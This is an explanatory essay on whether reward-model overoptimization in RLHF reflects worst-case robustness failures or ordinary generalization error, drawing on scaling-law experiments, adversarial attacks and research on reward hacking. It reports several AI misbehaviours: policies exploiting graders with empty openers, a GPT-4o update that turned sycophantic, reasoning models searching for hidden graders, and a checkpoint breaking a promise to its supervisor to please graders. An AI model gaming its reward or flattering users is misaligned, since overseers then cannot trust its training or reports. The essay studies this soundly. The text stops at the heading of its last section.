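# Is reward-model overoptimization a robustness failure or a generalization failure?

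## The measured decline and the two explanations of it

Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of which of two responses is better, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. At first the responses improve as the scores rise, but past some point the scores keep rising while the responses get worse. This failure is called reward-model overoptimization. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

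The *reward model* is the network that predicts preferences, and the *proxy reward* is the score it gives a response. The *gold reward* is the score that stands for true quality in an experiment. The *policy* is the language model being optimized, and the *reference policy* is the same model before optimization. Overoptimization occurs when further increases in the proxy reward lower the gold reward. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines it the same way.

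The effect has reached deployed products. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert describes a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and withdrew on 28 April. The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which outweighed the other signals during reinforcement learning. The model came to endorse almost anything, including one user's feeling of being both a god and a prophet. Offline benchmarks and A/B tests had looked good. Expert testers had said the model felt off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy.

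Researchers explain the decline in two ways. In the first, the optimizer acts as an adversary. It searches a very large number of possible responses for high scores, and so it ends up at the ones where the reward model is most wrong. In the second, the decline is ordinary prediction error. Optimization moves the policy toward responses unlike the reward model's training data, and learned predictors tend to do worse on unfamiliar inputs. The two look the same on a plot of proxy and gold reward, so telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a reward model learns, how an optimizer uses it and what the experiments measured.

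### From comparisons to a score

InstructGPT, an instruction-following model that OpenAI built from GPT-3, is a convenient example because its reward model later served as the standard of measurement in the main experiment on overoptimization. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) took a GPT-3 model already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, removed the last layer, which produces probabilities for the next word, and had the network output a single score r(x, y) for the response y to the prompt x. About 40 contractors supplied the judgements, each ranking between four and nine responses to the same prompt at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons.

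The link from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Under it, the probability that a person prefers response y⁺ to response y⁻ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of preference, and a difference of 2 to 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

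loss = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

where y⁺ is now the response that the labeller chose and the average runs over all comparisons in the dataset.

This loss constrains only differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, which is why researchers recentre the scores of different reward models before comparing them. More importantly here, the loss constrains scores only where labellers made comparisons. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that each prompt in principle has its own Bradley-Terry model. In practice, one network with shared parameters has to represent all of them. The score for a response unlike any in the dataset is extrapolated from those parameters, and nothing in training checks it.

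Reward models also make many mistakes on data like their training data. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues split the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time, the models predicted 72.4% of the training groups' choices and 69.6% of the held-out group's. Since people disagree with each other about as often, much of the error is presumably due to noise in the labels. But accuracy is an average over typical pairs, so it doesn't show whether the model is slightly wrong nearly everywhere or badly wrong in a few places, which is the point in dispute.

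### Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and KL divergence

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is *best-of-n* sampling, which requires no further training. The reference policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n means more optimization.

To put different amounts of optimization on one axis, researchers measure how far the resulting distribution of responses has moved from the reference policy's. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

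KL = E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

where π is the optimized policy, π_ref is the reference policy and the average runs over responses that π produces. It is zero when nothing has changed. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A divergence of 4 nats means that the optimized policy's responses are, in the geometric mean, about 55 times as probable under it as under the reference policy.

For best-of-n the divergence follows from n alone. Rank all possible responses to a prompt by proxy reward, and let u be the share of the reference policy's probability that lies at or below a given response. One draw lands at a value of u that is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws has the density n·u^(n−1), which is n times the original density at the very top and close to nothing over most of the range below. Averaging the logarithm of n·u^(n−1) under that density gives

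KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Ten draws cost 1.4 nats, a thousand cost 5.9 and sixty thousand cost 10.0. Each further nat requires about 2.7 times as many draws.

Many papers state this formula as an equality, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most choose the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when each response is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to contain the same one twice. That holds for most long answers and may fail for very short ones. The correction has little effect on the scaling curves for best-of-n, because their horizontal axis was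 computed from n and they remain valid as curves against n. It does weaken comparisons that plot best-of-n and reinforcement learning on the same axis.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In InstructGPT's case the policy received a prompt and wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Leaving aside a term that protects performance on ordinary text, the quantity to maximize was

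E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

The second part is the *KL penalty*, whose strength β the developers choose. Ouyang and colleagues say they added it to mitigate overoptimization. Beirami and colleagues give the exact solution to this objective, in which the best policy assigns each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)·e^(r(x,y)/β). Every extra point of proxy reward thus multiplies a response's probability relative to the others by e^(1/β), whether the point reflects quality or an error of the reward model.

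Best-of-n can only return a response sampled from the reference policy, while reinforcement learning can train the policy to often produce responses that the reference policy would in practice never generate.

### The experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Developers had run into overoptimization many times before anyone measured it carefully. Measuring it was expensive because plotting true quality against optimization takes many human judgements at many points. The founding study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), avoided this expense by using InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. The study defined true quality as that model's score.

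The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses that the policy had written to the same prompts, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. Gao and colleagues held out 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They dropped two smaller proxies whose accuracy was barely above chance. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, separately with best-of-n and PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. They shifted all scores so that the reference policy averages zero and scaled the gold scores to unit variance, so a gold reward of 1 is roughly one standard deviation above the policy's starting average.

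The proxies learned from responses that the policy had written before any optimization, so in the best-of-n runs every response they scored came from the same distribution as their training data. The highest-scoring of 60,000 responses is extremely rare in that distribution, but it still comes from it.

In every case the proxy reward kept climbing while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fit the gold reward R:

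best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

Each method has its own coefficients a and b, which depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of a fit all proxy sizes, and only b had to vary. In both cases b shrank as the proxy grew, so larger proxies allowed more optimization before the gold reward began to fall. More training data also helped.

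KL divergence behaves like a squared distance for small changes, so its square root, d, behaves like a distance. Aouad and colleagues give a reason to expect gains proportional to d. Suppose the gold rewards of the possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the starting policy chooses without regard to reward. Then no policy within a divergence of K can gain more than s·√(2K), however good its information. A perfect reward model would therefore produce a gain roughly linear in d. The term a·d in both formulas is also linear, but with a lower slope, and the rest of each formula is the loss from an imperfect reward model. The best-of-n formula is a·√KL − b·KL. Because the damage grows with the divergence and the benefit only with its square root, the damage must eventually exceed the benefit.

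Under these formulas, the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b), and falls to zero at twice that distance. The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at e times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right for very small distances, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this but kept the formula because the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

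The invented coefficients a = 1 and b = 0.25 in the best-of-n formula illustrate the scale of these effects.

| Draws (n) | KL in nats | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| about 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| about 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The gold reward peaks at 1.0 with about 148 draws. By 60,000 draws it has fallen to 0.66, about what four draws would give, and with 24 million draws the selected response would on average be no better than one taken at random. The reward falls slowly as draws are added because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws.

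It also means that someone who stopped at a thousand draws would see little of the decline, and Gao and colleagues were at first in something like this position. They chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula fitted there too. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose the formula, since a curve with two free coefficients can fit many gently curving trends. The reinforcement learning formula passed a weaker test: the researchers fitted it to the low-divergence part of existing runs and checked it on the rest. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

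The smooth curves don't rule out sudden exploits, because each point averages over many prompts, and the average of many abrupt failures can be smooth. Behaviour on single prompts is erratic. Gao and colleagues give one example, in which a proxy with 12 million parameters picked the best of n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 1 the answer was a ramble about mussels, with a gold score of −0.52. At n = 10 the winner was the right answer, a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 the winner was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34, and it was still winning at n = 1,000. By n = 3,000 the winner was a definition of a bore hole, and by n = 30,000 it was an account of potholes, which had the highest proxy score, 0.95.

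The pothole answer also had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge answer's, so the gold model ranked a wrong answer above the right one. The gold model is itself a learned reward model. Gao and colleagues measured how far the proxies depart from it, which may not match how far they depart from human judgement. Their caveats include that reward models may have correlated errors, which could keep the results from carrying over to human labels, and that the design leaves out any gap between what labellers mark as better and what people actually want. Nearly all of the experiments also used the InstructGPT setting, though the curves looked similar in a question-answering setting.

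More recently, Aouad and colleagues used the same design at a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They drew as many as 8,192 responses for each test prompt and plotted best-of-n on the same log n − (n − 1)/n axis. They pose the task as maximizing the proxy reward within a fixed KL budget, so the location of the peak matters for deciding how large to set that budget.

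### What the KL penalty did

Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on moving away from the reference policy, which seems the obvious protection if that movement causes the harm, had the same effect on the gold reward as ending the run sooner (early stopping). They set the penalty to zero in most of their reinforcement learning runs, but varied its strength in one set, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given divergence, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy reward but the same gold reward as runs without one. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the reference policy, at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against divergence.

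The extra proxy reward did not come with any gain in gold reward, so the gap between the two was strictly larger with a penalty than without. The researchers warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to the settings of the training algorithm. PPO also limits how much each update can change the policy, which slows its drift from the reference policy even when β is zero. They could not explain why this indirect restraint appeared to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

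Taken at face value, the result means that the KL penalty controls how far optimization goes along the curve but does not change the curve. Changing the curve requires a different reward model or a different way of using one, which means diagnosing the cause of the decline.

The experiment also shows that KL divergence from the reference policy is only a rough guide to how much optimization has taken place under one method, and does not show why the scores went wrong. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same stage, about ten times more by Lambert's reading of the published plots. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to reward, which adds divergence without changing either score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter the scores with little divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked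 much more alike, although reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between the two rewards and then reached a higher peak in gold reward.

### Average error and worst-case error

To state the two explanations exactly, let the reward model's error e(x, y) be the absolute difference between the proxy reward and the gold reward for a response y to a prompt x, once both rewards are on a common scale. Let P be the distribution of prompts and responses in the reward model's training data, and let Q be some other distribution, such as one with responses from a different language model. Let S(x) be a set of responses to x from which an adversary may pick. We can then measure how wrong the reward model is in three ways.

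- Error on the training distribution: E_P = average of e(x, y) over (x, y) drawn from P
- Error on a shifted distribution: E_Q = average of e(x, y) over (x, y) drawn from Q
- Worst-case error: E_max = average over prompts x of the largest e(x, y) among all y in S(x)

E_P and E_max follow a standard pair of definitions that *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) gives for classifiers. Nominal risk is the average loss over the data. Adversarial risk is the average of the largest loss that any permitted perturbation of each input can cause. For images, the permitted set usually consists of small pixel changes, but for a reward model there is no such natural choice. Under best-of-n, one can take the set S(x) to be the n responses drawn, while under reinforcement learning the set's limits are much less clear.

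A *generalization failure* is a high value of E_P, measured on new examples, or of E_Q. A *robustness failure* is a high value of E_max, the error on the inputs where the model errs most. A reward model that generalizes well on average can still make very large errors on some responses. If one response in 100,000 has an error of 5 and the rest have none, the average error is 0.00005, but the worst-case error over any set containing the bad response is 5. If Q produces only responses from the permitted set, E_Q cannot exceed E_max, so a reward model with a small worst-case error also generalizes within that set.

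Writers in machine learning use "robustness" more broadly than this. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, divides the subject into adversarial robustness and robustness to natural perturbations, and notes that the latter overlaps with work on distribution shift and out-of-distribution data. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of adversarial methods in deep learning, treats "robustness to distribution shifts" and "out-of-distribution generalization" as the same thing. Research on reward models also uses the word broadly. Hong and colleagues put robustness in their title, but they test accuracy on new prompts, on responses from language models absent from the training data, and on both together. They define overoptimization as rising accuracy on familiar data alongside poor accuracy on these unfamiliar combinations. In the terms above, poor accuracy on any of these tests is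 a generalization failure. From here on, "robustness" refers only to the worst case.

Some writers also use "generalization" narrowly. Lambert contrasts overoptimization with overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on held-out examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy improves on the proxy even on validation prompts, so he concludes that overoptimization "isn't a generalization problem" and that the fault lies in the metric. He is right about the policy's success at raising the score, but he doesn't address the reward model's own errors on a shifted distribution, which are the subject of the generalization explanation. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024), for example, traces overoptimization to reward models' limited ability to generalize to unseen prompts and responses.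 Gao and colleagues also lean toward failure outside the training distribution as the main cause of the downturn.

### Where the explanations part

Under both explanations, the reward model's error on the optimized policy's own responses is high once optimization has gone too far. The distribution of those responses can't serve as Q in a test of the generalization explanation, because every case of overoptimization would then count as a generalization failure by definition. The optimizer produced that distribution by selecting for high proxy reward, which favours responses that the reward model overrates. Q should instead contain responses that are equally unfamiliar to the reward model but were not selected for their score on it.

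The generalization explanation predicts high error on such a Q, because the reward model is wrong about a whole region of responses and would give unreliable scores to any policy that produced responses there, whatever the reason. The robustness explanation predicts modest error, because the serious errors are on a small number of responses scattered among many that the model scores correctly, and a policy reaches them only by optimizing the proxy reward.

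Good average accuracy at the start offers little protection in either case. For best-of-n, the density n·u^(n−1) never exceeds n, so selection raises no response's probability by more than a factor of n, and the average error after selection is at most n times the average error before it. This bound is useful at n = 10, but at n = 60,000 an average error of 0.01 on the reference policy's responses guarantees only that the error after selection is at most 600, which is uninformative when most scores lie within a few points of zero. Whether the actual error approaches the bound depends on how the errors are distributed and whether they coincide with high proxy reward.

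Some robustness requirements fall between the average case and the worst case. Robey and colleagues study predictors that must be right on all but a small fraction of the permitted perturbations, with the designer choosing the fraction. Best-of-n also falls somewhere between the two cases. It reaches roughly the top 1/n of what the reference policy writes, not the worst response in the whole space of text, so overrated responses that make up much less than 1/n of the policy's output will seldom come up.

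The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Suppose, for illustration, that a reward model badly overrates one response in 100,000 and scores the rest correctly. If a developer suspects poor coverage and has people label another 100,000 random pairs, only about two of those 200,000 responses will be overrated ones. Yet best-of-60,000 will draw at least one overrated response on about 45% of prompts, and will return it if its score is high enough. Random labelling finds too few of these errors to fix them. *Adversarial training* would help, which means deliberately searching for inputs on which the model fails, labelling them correctly and training on them.

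A reward model might instead overrate every response of some kind that its training data lacked. A few hundred labelled examples of that kind would expose the error without any search, and would probably go a long way toward fixing it. An *ensemble*, which is a set of reward models trained with different random seeds or data, might reveal the problem even before anyone labelled those examples, because models that have never seen a kind of response may disagree about it. The developer could then use *pessimism*, which means optimizing a low estimate of the reward wherever the models disagree. Adversarial training would probably also find the problem, but Robey and colleagues list its known drawbacks for classifiers: it worsens performance on ordinary inputs, makes optimization harder, and for some classes of problem cannot learn a worst-case predictor from a finite number of examples, even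 though an average-case predictor can be learned. A developer whose reward model merely lacked coverage would take on these drawbacks to fix a problem that broader preference data could have fixed.

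## The case for a robustness failure

In this account, the training process acts as an adversary, though without intent. Its updates make high-scoring responses more common, whether they are better or just overrated, so a long enough run amounts to a search for the reward model's errors.

A line of algebra shows how close this comes to an attack. Write the proxy reward as r = g + ε, where g is the gold reward and ε is the reward model's signed error, positive for an overrated response. With no KL penalty, reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the average proxy reward fastest, and that direction is the sum of two others:

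∇E[r] = ∇E[g] + ∇E[ε]

The first term improves the responses. The second is the direction an attacker would take if its only aim were to make the reward model overrate the policy. Early in training, the policy has many ordinary faults, and correcting them raises g. Once most of those gains have been made, a larger share of the remaining possible gains comes from raising ε. The gold reward starts to fall when the changes that raise ε lower g by more than the first term raises it.

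The same equation holds if the reward model is inaccurate only on unfamiliar responses, so it is not evidence for either explanation by itself. The case for a robustness failure also relies on the empirical premise that trained networks make severe errors on some inputs even where they are accurate on average, and that simple optimizers can find those inputs.

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues made the robustness argument in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a year before Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization. They describe one neural network that serves as a learned measure of utility and a second that is trained to maximize it. Because the second network is rewarded for finding and exploiting any errors in the first, they argue that networks that encode proxies must become "more adversarially robust" and that developers should regularly test learned reward functions for loopholes.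 They illustrate the problem with a boat-racing agent that earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. That agent exploited a game's score, so the example shows what optimizers do with a bad objective but is little evidence of how often learned reward models are bad in this way.

### Ability and incentive

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, built a research agenda on this argument. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave and colleagues (2023) observe that most proposals for aligning an AI system use a *helper* system to train or check the *main* one. In RLHF, the reward model is the helper and the policy is the main system. The risk depends on whether the main system can exploit the helper and has an incentive to. Gleave and colleagues rated five families of methods on both factors, and call the ratings subjective.

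| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight (AI systems help people judge the main system's work) | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative amplification (a model learns to imitate the answers it gives after consulting copies of itself) | High | Low | Medium |
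| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

"Incentive" here means what the training signal rewards. When the signal is a reward model's score, exploiting the reward model is part of the training objective, and Gleave and colleagues think this explains why reward hacking is so common. A model trained to match demonstrations is not rewarded for fooling a helper, and its closest equivalent to reward hacking is overfitting the demonstrations. Auditing tools provide no training signal, but developers create some pressure toward fooling them by stopping or adjusting a run because of an audit, much as researchers overfit a test set by consulting it too often.

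The table implies that the same reward model, with the same errors, should do more harm as a training signal than as a final check, even when the responses are equally unfamiliar.

Gleave and colleagues add that the adversary might be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD". SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the routine procedure that adjusts a network's parameters a little at a time, and it has no beliefs about the reward model. FAR.AI's 2024 study *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* makes the same point about a "student" model that puts adversarial pressure on its "teacher". In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) write that in RLHF the policy "itself acts as an adaptive adversary". When a developer patches the reward model so that a fixed list of trick inputs stops working, an adaptive adversary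 moves on to whatever still scores highly.

### What attacks on other systems have shown

Most of the evidence for the empirical premise comes from systems other than reward models. Gleave and colleagues knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. In early 2023, the best image classifier correctly labelled 91.0% of ordinary photographs on ImageNet, a standard test. The best method with a mathematical guarantee secured 77.8% accuracy against very small changes to the image, and 54.6% against changes three times as large, which people still could not see. By then, researchers had been working on the problem for almost a decade.

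Such weaknesses can persist in highly capable systems. Gleave and colleagues tested this with KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. They chose Go because they expected programs designed to beat opponents to be unusually hard to exploit. They trained an adversary with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. An early adversary had won 99% of games when KataGo did not look ahead, but lost once KataGo searched 32 positions. A later one still won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions, although about 2,000 are enough for strongly superhuman play. An adversary that started from random parameters was winning decisively after 0.3% of KataGo's training time, or after 6% when it faced a version that developers had hardened.

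This is good evidence that a system can perform very well on average and terribly in the worst case, and that reinforcement learning can find the worst cases with little compute. It is weaker evidence about RLHF. The Go adversaries earned reward only by winning, so they trained entirely to defeat KataGo, whereas a policy in RLHF earns much of its reward by writing better responses. Gleave and colleagues also concede that most known adversarial examples look like incompetence, and that KataGo has trouble with positions that require careful counting. In the terms above, a weakness across one kind of position is a generalization failure, even if it took a search to find it.

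Evidence on scale is mixed too. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* built classifiers for tasks such as spam detection from language models of various sizes, then attacked them by appending ten tokens to each text. Without any defence, larger models tended to be only slightly more robust. Chance factors such as the random seed or the choice of training checkpoint could matter more than a doubling in size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. By contrast, the proxy reward models of Gao and colleagues withstood optimization smoothly better as they grew. If the decline in gold reward came mainly from scattered weak spots like those such attacks find, one might expect it to vary with size just as erratically. The comparison is loose, since appending ten tokens is a much narrower attack than choosing the whole response, but it counts somewhat against the strongest version of the robustness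 explanation.

Gleave and colleagues were not optimistic about solving adversarial robustness. They gave researchers a 20% chance of solving it before transformative AI arrives, a 45% chance of solving it afterwards, and a 35% chance of never solving it. Their agenda includes better training methods and scaling laws for robustness, which would show whether the gap between average and worst-case performance narrows as models grow. But they were most excited by what they call fault-tolerant alignment, meaning methods that work even though the helpers remain exploitable.

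One such method would periodically return the policy to an earlier checkpoint and retrain it with the current, corrected reward model. The reward model would then only have to avoid repeating an error, which is easier than resisting every exploit the first time. Developers could also compare the new policy with the one trained on the old reward model, since a large difference would suggest that the old policy had been exploiting that model. Another suggestion is to use several unrelated kinds of check, so that a bad response that passes one may still fail another.

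### How this differs from fooling an image classifier

In a textbook adversarial attack on an image classifier, small changes to the pixels leave a photograph looking the same to a person, so its correct label has not changed. If the classifier's output changes, the new output is wrong.

A policy can write any text and does not have to stay close to an original response. Since a different text may deserve a different score, someone has to judge the text before calling its score an error. Hendrycks and colleagues had already urged researchers to look beyond small perturbations, pointing out that malware only has to evade the detector and need not resemble any particular harmless program. Tamber and colleagues avoid much of this judging by making small edits to a response that lost a comparison and counting a success if the edited version outscores the response that won. Their search scores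 up to 256 edited versions at each step for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 versions of a single text. They report that less exhaustive searches made models look misleadingly robust, so the failure of a brief attack is not a good reason to trust a reward model.

In RLHF the only budget is a limit on KL divergence, if developers impose one at all, and KL divergence doesn't measure quality. Suppose a reward model overrates any response ending in a certain stock phrase, and the reference policy ends one response in 1,000 that way. A policy that always used the phrase and otherwise wrote as before would have a divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, well below the 10 nats that Gao and colleagues reached with best-of-n. If the policy did this on only one prompt in ten, its average divergence would be 0.7 nats, less than that of best-of-n with five draws. Because the budget limits only the average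 over prompts, a policy can stay within it while changing drastically on a few of them.

The policy has one disadvantage compared with many attackers of image classifiers, who can read the classifier's parameters and calculate which changes to the image will help most. A policy in RLHF learns only from the scores of responses it has already written. But its parameters retain whatever worked, so an exploit found during RLHF can carry over to new prompts, whereas an attack on a classifier yields one misclassified image.

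The threat is also, as Gleave and colleagues put it, "internal, not external". Disconnecting the system from every network would not reduce it, because the reward model has to read the policy's responses to score them.

### The strength of an untargeted optimizer

A sceptic can accept that reward models have terrible worst-case errors and still doubt that RLHF finds them. Unlike a dedicated attack, RLHF does not search for errors. It can reinforce an overrated response only if the policy writes it, and a policy that starts out writing competently seldom produces the strange strings that such attacks find. On this view, an ordinary training run is such a weak adversary that the reward model's more mundane faults will cause harm first.

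A result from Gao and colleagues gives the sceptic some support. They optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. If the policy is the adversary, the more capable policy should be more dangerous. The larger policy started with better responses and had less to gain, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. It also moved less from its starting point in a given number of training steps. Gao and colleagues concluded that larger policies do not apply more optimization power to the reward model. Someone who holds the robustness view could answer that the adversary is the training algorithm, which was the same in both runs. The study also compared only two sizes, so it cannot show what happens with policies that are many times more capable.

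The main reply to the sceptic is that weak attacks are enough to fool a reward model. Gleave and colleagues note that many algorithms for generating adversarial examples are far simpler than the networks they defeat. They also point out that reward models have given high scores to gibberish even when developers kept collecting new data during training, so developers needed a KL penalty to keep policies writing sensible text. Developers can keep correcting the reward model during a run, but Gleave and colleagues see a significant risk that the policy will find exploits faster than people can correct them.

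*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes an ordinary reinforcement learning run that collapsed. The judge, a language model called Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each of the policy's answers with a reference solution and decided whether to reward it. The policy stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge consistently rewarded. The researchers had not set up the training to exploit the judge's weaknesses. They later found the same vulnerability across datasets, prompt formats and model families, and some judges accepted even non-word symbols.

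The judge was a general-purpose language model, not a reward model trained on preferences, so the case does not transfer directly to reward models. It does show that an optimizer can find severe errors without looking for them. The errors may not have been hard to find, since a policy could easily produce a short, empty opener by chance. A judge that accepts such openers across many datasets is wrong about a whole class of answers with no content, which resembles a gap in coverage as much as an isolated weak spot.

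By contrast, *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes the search deliberate. It trains a policy, the Hacker, to find weaknesses in a frozen reward model, while a second network, the Auditor, learns to recognize the resulting exploits from the reward model's internal representations. A Hacker trained on gaming code tasks also became more sycophantic, although it received no direct reward for sycophancy. If a reward model's exploitable errors were unrelated, practice on one kind should not have produced another. The transfer suggests that many exploits have something in common, which would make them easier for an untargeted optimizer to find but also less like the scattered errors described by the pure robustness explanation. Experiments can test directly whether the decline in gold reward requires a search aimed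 at one model's particular errors.

### Policies that reason about their grader

The adversary described so far has to produce an exploit by chance before training can reinforce it. A policy with some information about how its grader works could instead find an exploit by reasoning and use it on the first attempt.

This is *adversarial Goodhart* in Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 classification of the forms of Goodhart's law. Gao and colleagues describe it as the policy actively manipulating the proxy. They did not expect their experiments to capture it, because their models were not powerful enough for such strategies. They thought it plausible that later systems would be, perhaps with an abrupt change in behaviour, and warned that their scaling laws might then break down. Their reasoning applies only to deliberate manipulation, and leaves open whether blind optimization found worst-case errors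 in the same runs.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training. As training progressed, the model's written reasoning referred more and more often to how a task might be scored or monitored. The model speculated about hidden tests and sometimes searched its working environment for a grader that it assumed was there. Longer reasoning did not explain the change, since in one environment such references increased steadily while the length stayed about the same. Yet the rate of successful reward hacking the researchers observed across the training environments stayed very low, which suggests that reasoning about a grader rarely led to defeating it.

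A model's reasoning about whether it is being tested doesn't have to be adversarial. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* objects that any capable language model will form hypotheses about the process that produced its input. If the input looks like a test, guessing that it is a test is ordinary inference. The model's beliefs about the grader matter for overoptimization only if they change what it does.

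Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, measured exactly this. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain feature of code, for example list comprehensions (a compact way of writing loops in Python), while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers ordinary for-loops. The second copy learned the reverse. Both then wrote code. The *grader gap* is the difference between the two copies in how often they used the feature:

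grader gap = rate of the feature when graders want it − rate of the feature when graders want its opposite

Because the other authority always wants the opposite of the graders, a positive gap means the model tends to do what the graders want. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), defines reward-seeking as this causal sensitivity of behaviour to beliefs about what the grader prefers. A model may infer that it is being tested if the prompt states these beliefs, and training them into the model avoids this problem.

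Across checkpoints from an o3 training run without safety training, the grader gap tended to grow while gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed small, so the model was not just becoming more obedient in general. The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then could not finish its task without it. Beliefs about what graders rewarded had much more influence on whether a late checkpoint kept its promise than on whether an early one did. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues also measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, showed a much smaller change.

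DeepLearning.AI's article *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports similar signs in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, whose internal activations showed awareness of grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the response mentioned grading. Højmark and colleagues consider this consistent with their trend, but not a measurement of reward-seeking.

None of this yet shows adversarial Goodhart against a reward model like those Gao and colleagues studied. The invented documents described graders for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward depends on whether an answer is correct, and OpenAI's examples of reasoning about grading mostly concern hidden tests, monitors and evaluation scorers. A model can often infer what a hidden test checks from the task itself. But a learned reward model's errors are accidents of its data and training,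 and a policy optimizing for a high score may be unable to find them without trying many responses. It could still anticipate faults that reward models tend to share, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, and exploit those without any search.

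## The case for a generalization failure

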